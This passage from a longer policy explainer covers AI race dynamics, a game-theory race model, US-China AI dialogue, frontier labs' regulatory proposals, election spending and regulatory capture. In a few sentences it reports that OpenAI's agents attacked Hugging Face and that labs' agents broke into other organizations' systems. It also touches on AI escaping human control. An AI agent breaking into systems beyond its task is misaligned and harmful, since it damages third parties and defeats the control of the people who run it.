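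Her criticism is only partly fair to Amodei, who has slowed his own company down and proposed a specific waiting period without first demanding a larger lead. It applies much better to politicians who never say how large a lead would be enough. They could answer her by committing to a figure, for example in a law that requires a 90-day waiting period for as long as a named public body puts the lead above six months. Estimates for the same year differ by several months, so people would dispute the measurement, but evidence could settle that dispute.

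Thezvi agrees with Amodei that America has room for reasonable precautions, but thinks its lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially when considering whether China would advance the frontier itself after catching up. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause depends on China and how much depends on his belief that labs can build the technology safely.

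### Racing to the precipice

A simple mathematical model shows when competition makes developers careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams that race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
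3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve by changing only its own. When the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win instead of a loss is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

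s = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity lower the level of safety. A larger μ raises it, because cutting corners then matters less compared with skill.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap Δ (delta) between the best two teams. The leader always wins, but it must not be so careful that the runner-up would gain by taking a bigger risk and overtaking it. The most safety it can afford is

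s = Δ / e

With maximum enmity and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Either doubling the gap to 0.6 or halving enmity to 0.5 lowers that chance to 40%.

The chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from their formulas, is as follows:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities known |
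|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a level of precaution that suits an average race. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a close rival behind it has to cut safety to stay in front. In the last row, where there is less hostility, knowing about rivals is no more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability, because a leader that can see it is well ahead can be careful.

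The real race is closest to the case in which all competitors know each other's capabilities, because test scores are public, although labs can still hide unreleased models. In the race model, the harm comes from knowing competitors' capabilities, whereas the state laws mostly require companies to publish information about their precautions, so this is not an argument against safety reports in themselves.

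Armstrong and colleagues don't include regulation, but their case with known capabilities is easy to extend to it. If enmity stays at 1 and the gap at 0.3, and a law requires the leader, but not its rival, to have a safety level of at least 0.6, the rival can win with a level just below 0.3. The chance of disaster is still about 70%, and the lead passes to the rival, as opponents of regulation fear. If the law binds both teams, the rival cannot go below 0.6, so the leader can go up to almost 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster then falls to just over 10%.

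The extended model supports Amodei's claim that a lead limits how careful the leader can be, and it makes a strong case for common rules. But it favors the race argument by assuming that every precaution slows a team down, that the first team to finish takes everything, and that a follower never depends on the leader. A rule that delays a lab by a few days would hardly change the scores, and a rule that prevents theft would widen the gap. The model also gives losing teams no second chance, whereas real labs have so far taken turns in the lead without any of them winning for good.

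### Is losing the lead worse than the risk?

Amodei argues that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger". In his view, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks American companies are trying to avoid. Even if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic similarly argues in its scenarios for 2028 that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules that govern it.

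Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is supposed to be in. A country could have the best model for mathematics while another has better drones, more robots in its factories or stronger cyber defenses. Anyone arguing that a Chinese lead would be dangerous would have to name the ability, show that it works outside a test, and explain why the United States could not counter it or catch up with the next release. A Chinese system that could break into American weapons undetected would meet that standard, but a few months in first place on a general index would not.

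He also finds that the essay contradicts itself. Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, but when he turns to China he assumes the same systems would be weapons the state controls. If a Chinese lab would probably lose control of its AI, Beijing would not dominate anyone with it, although the outcome might be just as bad for everyone. Bauschard adds that a huge American lead would also be dangerous. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it believed American companies were about to reach human-level AI.

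It helps to write the comparison down. Let a rule lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by a, and raise the chance that China takes the lead by b. The rule is worth having if

a × (harm of a catastrophe) > b × (harm of losing the lead)

Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the chance of losing the lead to China by five. The rule is then worth having if a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as losing the lead. A disclosure law that delays labs by a few days barely affects the lead, so even a small reduction in risk would justify it. A one-year pause by American labs alone could raise the chance of losing the lead by 50 points or more, and it might even make a catastrophe more likely if the Chinese labs that took over were more careless. People who agree on how bad each outcome would be can therefore still disagree about a pause,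 and people who fear China greatly can still support a disclosure law like SB 53.

China could also pull ahead in areas other than frontier models. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is most likely to win in applications, such as factories, drones and robots, and that broad laws on everyone who uses AI are a bigger worry than safety duties on a few giant companies. Its example is Colorado's 2024 law, which required yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI for decisions. On that view, the China argument is strongest against rules that have little to do with frontier safety.

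### Rules for both sides

If Chinese labs had to meet the same requirements, most of the race argument would disappear. The two governments have begun to talk. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States said both sides had agreed to that name. A day later, China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term, according to Reuters. An incident channel could help prevent a misunderstanding during an attack by runaway agents, but neither it nor the dialogue limits what anyone may train.

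Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement. Narrow promises have a modest precedent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections, and neither side had much reason to break the promise.

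A speed limit would give both sides a strong reason to cheat, so each would want to check on the other. Amodei compares it to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles during the Cold War, but The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles. From outside, a data center where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty is a closer comparison. It prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but still allowed underground tests.

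Belfield proposes inspection from inside, by an international agency modeled on the one that monitors nuclear energy. The agency would check each country's rules, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. The method could catch a large secret run on known chips. It would have more trouble detecting self-improvement, because reinforcement learning consists largely of a model producing answers, as it also does for customers. Access to imported chips also becomes a somewhat weaker incentive as DeepSeek moves to Huawei's chips.

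China also has to want an agreement. The New Indian Express describes a newer race model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends on the gap between leader and follower, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Amodei fears one of the model's four outcomes, in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. That outcome ends if the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if its chip supply is cut. American companies could change the follower's view by showing Chinese officials what the companies' own agents had done in tests. The newspaper complains that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

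## Do the largest labs want rules that protect them from rivals?

The largest labs probably want such rules to some extent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each asked for rules that they could meet more easily than smaller competitors, and parts of their plans suit companies that keep their models closed. But most of the rules they have backed exempt small companies, and they disagree about the provisions that would burden them most. A company that sincerely feared its own models would ask for many of the same rules as one that wanted to keep competitors out, so the requests alone aren't enough to establish the motive.

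### Three plans in six weeks

All three companies published plans between June 2 and July 14, 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues for aviation-style powers to block or reverse a release that fails outside tests. Anthropic's (2026) accompanying framework covers developers above 10^25 FLOP that also have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. These developers would test their own models, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of their conclusions. Anthropic leaves open whether an agency could stop a model on its own authority or would have to persuade a court.

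OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes mandatory pre-release testing of the most capable models by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, once it has enough staff. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments", and a company could release its model if the tests ran past a legal deadline. On July 1 Sam Altman also called for a US-led international forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that follow them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

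In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and a federal agency oversees. Labs would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

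| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who falls under the rules | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that also pass a revenue or spending test | Any developer whose model passes set benchmarks | Developers of the most capable models |
| Who tests | The company, then an independent evaluator | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | CAISI, plus certified outside assessors |
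| Who can block a release | A federal agency, perhaps only through a court | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails stays off the US market | Nobody |
| State laws on frontier safety | Stay, unless Congress passes something at least as strong as Anthropic's plan | Not mentioned | Federal law replaces them |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes all three as proposing bodies that can limit access to models they judge too dangerous. That fits Altman's forum, which could withhold technology from those who break its rules, but not OpenAI's plan for the United States.

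In September OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. This was a smaller change than it sounded, since the June blueprint already included mandatory tests and audits, though Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) treated it as a major push. OpenAI's statement of the new position, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), added a demand that developers monitor models for misbehavior. The company also endorsed four California bills, including the two on outside assessors and auditors, and conceded that it had previously declined to endorse some of the four. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that a well-resourced lab already does everything OpenAI wanted to make compulsory.

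### What the companies said earlier

OpenAI has changed its position the most. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, as Google and Meta did, and lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but it now lists itself as a supporter of both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 and, after getting some of them, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it supported both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Amodei says he asked for so little until 2026 because nobody yet knew what shape the risks would take, so a stricter law might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers.

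OpenAI's position also changed within one summer. On July 15, Lehane (2026) warned states against "policy creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Five weeks later, the company asked California to toughen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and meet stricter cybersecurity standards, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Between these two statements, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. The attack could have changed minds inside the company, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to repair its reputation.

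Nvidia and Meta back open models. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that they give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. He got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Axios doesn't name Anthropic among the signatories. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and distillation, though the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison).

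Meta and Nvidia have their own interests in this debate. Meta's Llama models were open, and Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run models themselves than if they all rent them from three suppliers.

### Where the election money went

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws, while Public First wants stricter rules.

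| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife ($25 million); Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each in 2025) | Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still open | 10 of 17 |
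| New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for him |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, written just after the election, gives the totals and results. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) gives the amounts for Leading the Future's donors, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports Amodei's gift. Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it went to elections. The gift could still help campaigns indirectly if it pays for work the group would otherwise have funded itself, because that frees other donors' money for campaigns.

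The filings don't show everything. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The totals also leave out Meta, which set up its own committees in 2025 for state elections and gave the California one $20 million.

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act. He lost his congressional primary in June after the two networks had spent $21.3 million on his race, by Sledge's count from federal records. NDTV Profit's later figures add up to $23 million. OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, but its president, Brockman, was one of the biggest donors to a group that spent $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress. Brockman gave his own money, not the company's, and dropped plans to give a second $25 million after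 OpenAI employees protested. Public First also backed Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a seat in the House. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

OpenAI's president has financed opponents of safety rules, which he would have had little reason to do if all the leading labs saw those rules as protection from competitors. He may have wanted to block the tougher rules and keep the mild ones. Even so, his donations are evidence against the claim that the industry's leaders are united behind regulation.

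### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that the companies a law is supposed to restrain shape it to suit themselves. Critics of the AI labs make a narrower charge, that established companies back rules they can afford to follow and their rivals cannot. A company can do this while being honest about the danger, if it prefers, among several rules that would reduce it, the one that hurts competitors most.

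The cost of compliance matters here because much of it is fixed. Writing a framework, hiring a safety team and paying an auditor cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Take an invented rule that costs any developer $10 million a year, and two developers that each keep 10% of their revenue as profit:

| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
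| Revenue | $500 million | $50 billion |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 2% | 0.02% |
| Profit before the rule | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Share of profit lost | 20% | 0.2% |

The larger company could gain from the rule overall. The rule costs it $10 million, which is the profit on $100 million of sales, or 0.2% of its revenue. If the rule stops rivals from taking more than $100 million of its sales, the company saves more profit than it spends on the rule.

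OpenAI described this mechanism in 2025, when it wrote to Newsom to argue against state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." A year later, Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specializes in AI control systems, used the same argument against OpenAI. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules in California could create a "moat" around established companies, but added that the protections might be needed anyway.

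Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks the labs' fears about safety are "very genuinely held". But he argues in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the labs would form a "safety cartel" if governments let them decide which risks are acceptable and who may compete. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending enormous sums while cheaper models catch up with theirs, which gives them a strong reason to want protection from rivals that their technology no longer provides.

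Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, answered Amodei's September essay by arguing that the call to slow down looked like a disguised scheme against competition, in which "market-dominant" labs would write the safety standards for everyone (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Mills also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, and that critics expect it to leave out open-source developers. Gomez is also a competitor, and he has been warning customers that depending on foreign AI providers, to which Cohere sells an alternative, is a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*).

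### Who would actually pay?

The thresholds count against the charge where small firms are concerned, because a typical start-up would have few or no duties under the American state laws and Anthropic's framework. Companies that have just crossed the threshold would have to pay the $10 million. If the duties begin at $500 million in revenue, the smaller developer in the example has to grow to $600 million before it makes as much profit as it did before the rule applied. This would burden a mid-sized challenger, but only temporarily if it keeps growing.

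Unlike Anthropic's framework, Hassabis' plan has no revenue or spending test. It exempts "non-frontier models, say from startups or academia". Tern, the invented start-up with a leading model, would therefore have to go through the whole process, while Anthropic's framework would exempt it. Google doesn't need protection from start-ups with mediocre models, but Hassabis' exemption doesn't cover a start-up like Tern, which could take Google's customers.

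Tern's model could be as dangerous as a large lab's, so lawmakers could keep the tests and have the large labs pay for them. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money for his standards body, but he doesn't say how companies would split the cost.

### A queue for the assessors

The newsletter amuse on X makes a subtler version of the argument. If a law requires an outside assessment and only a few organizations are licensed to do one, a developer that can't get an appointment can't release its model, even though the law doesn't forbid anyone to compete.

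Suppose three licensed assessors can each complete four assessments a year, for a total of 12. Five established labs each release two major models a year and keep assessors on retainer, which uses up ten assessments. If six newcomers each need one, four will have to wait until the next year, even though the same law applies to every lab. A lab with billions in revenue can survive a delay of several months, but a start-up may run out of money.

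As amuse on X acknowledges, the FRONTIER Act avoids the worst of this because only its top tier must hire a licensed verifier. Newcomers could still be affected by the shortage if the same few organizations also did the yearly audits the bill requires of smaller labs. The newsletter suggests publishing waiting times, giving rejected developers written reasons, and letting a developer take its test results to a different assessor without starting again.

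The labs' own plans deal with the problem to different degrees. OpenAI's plan would let a company release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so no company would be stuck waiting, but some dangerous models could be released untested in a busy month. Anthropic suggests grants for new evaluators and, eventually, a government agency that could do the evaluations itself. Anthropic would also consider assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, which would stop a large lab from reserving the friendliest ones.

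### Rules written for closed models

The evidence for the charge of regulatory capture is stronger on open-weight models. Several proposals assume that a developer keeps control of its model after release. Anthropic's framework would let an agency require a company to restrict access to a model already in use, and Hassabis expects labs to fix critical weaknesses found after release. Neither measure works on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

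The way assessors measure risk matters even more. Anthropic would judge a model "as deployed", taking its active safeguards into account, and OpenAI wants tests of whole systems for government use. Two companies with identical models could then get different results. A company that sells access through a server with a filter that stops 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack might pass, while one that publishes the weights might fail.

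This result could be correct, since the open version would help more attackers. But it also means that a rule can make one business model much harder to approve than another without mentioning open weights. Defenders of open models reply that an assessor who measures only the chance of misuse leaves out the models' benefits. For example, a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone, and security researchers can inspect it.

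The American labs don't all take the same side. OpenAI and Google signed Huang's letter, and Lehane writes that frontier safety policy shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name". Hassabis reserves seats for open-source representatives on the board of his standards body. The seats give open-source developers some protection, but they won't help much if the companies that pay for the body also help write its first tests.

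The labs' commercial interest is most obvious with Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and which customers can run without paying the American labs anything. Tom's Hardware cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about these models in July. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls it "very suspicious timing" that the labs began asking for a slower pace just as Chinese developers were undercutting them on price. She also believes the labs are worried about safety.

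Some of the proposals would hurt Chinese rivals. OpenAI wants to bar frontier models from federal systems unless they have had a recognized safety evaluation. Under the mandatory stage of Hassabis' plan, a frontier-class DeepSeek model would have to pass an assessment before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Both rules would also apply to American models, and CAISI's tests have found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models, so a fair assessor might reject some of them. Anthropic's proposals on distillation are harder to separate from its business interests. It wants labs to warn one another and the government about attempts to copy their models, which would slow competitors whether or not the copies were dangerous.

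### The antitrust exemption

Labs that want to coordinate on safety may need permission. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition. Lawfare warns that courts might still condemn an agreed pause in AI development, because it would look like rivals agreeing on when to release products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case could deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests.

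In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" when developers share threat intelligence and test methods. Amodei asked in September for government mediation or a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. According to Mills, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in July that would exempt labs from antitrust law when they share information about threats, including distillation. Its sponsors say price-fixing would remain illegal.

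The risk of an exemption depends on what it lets the companies agree to do. Customers lose nothing if Anthropic tells OpenAI about a new way to trick a model into explaining how to make a pathogen. But if the two agree that neither will release a better model before June, customers wait longer and neither company faces a competing launch from the other, even if the delay improves safety. As Mills describes it, the Banks–Schiff bill covers only the first kind of cooperation. Sharing information can also do harm, though. If the companies share a list of accounts suspected of distillation, a legitimate start-up on the list could lose access to every leading model at once and might never learn why.

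Congress could avoid part of the problem by setting the waiting period itself. The labs would then be obeying a law and wouldn't need to agree with one another. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends that the G7 governments accept the standards AI executives offered them last summer, but bring government and civil society into the process and make the results enforceable.

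### Telling concern from self-interest

A proposal is more convincing evidence of concern if it would burden the company that makes it more than its rivals. Anthropic's framework meets this test fairly well, because a power to block releases threatens the labs with the most capable models first, and Anthropic wants fines to rise with global revenue. Its November draft bill is more cautious. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge. OpenAI's refusal to let CAISI block anything is what one would expect from a company protecting its freedom to sell, though it could also reflect honest doubt about whether a young agency would decide well.

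The voluntary actions of the companies and their employees are also evidence of their motives. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks and OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. Both companies lost time, and neither step held back competitors. OpenAI employees who own shares could lose money if growth slows, yet they objected to Brockman's donations against regulation. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This evidence isn't conclusive, because shareholders would also gain from rules that protect their companies from rivals, but it's hard to believe that so many employees signed mainly to keep companies such as Cohere out of the market.

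Timing is weaker evidence than Loke suggests. The labs' agents broke into other organizations' systems in the same year that cheap Chinese models became a serious commercial threat, so calls for regulation would have grown louder in 2026 under either explanation. Vice President JD Vance said in September that he was uneasy about frontier companies asking for the rules, according to amuse on X. His unease is reasonable, but the companies would also have looked suspicious if they hadn't asked for any rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

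Lawmakers could learn more by changing a proposal and watching who still supports it. They could keep every safety duty in a bill and remove the parts that favor incumbents, for instance by paying for a newcomer's first assessment, barring large labs from reserving assessors' time, and giving developers a right to appeal if a shared blacklist cuts them off. A lab that mainly worries about catastrophe should accept those amendments readily. If its lobbyists fought them while its executives kept calling for regulation, critics would have much better evidence than they have now that the lab wants protection from rivals.
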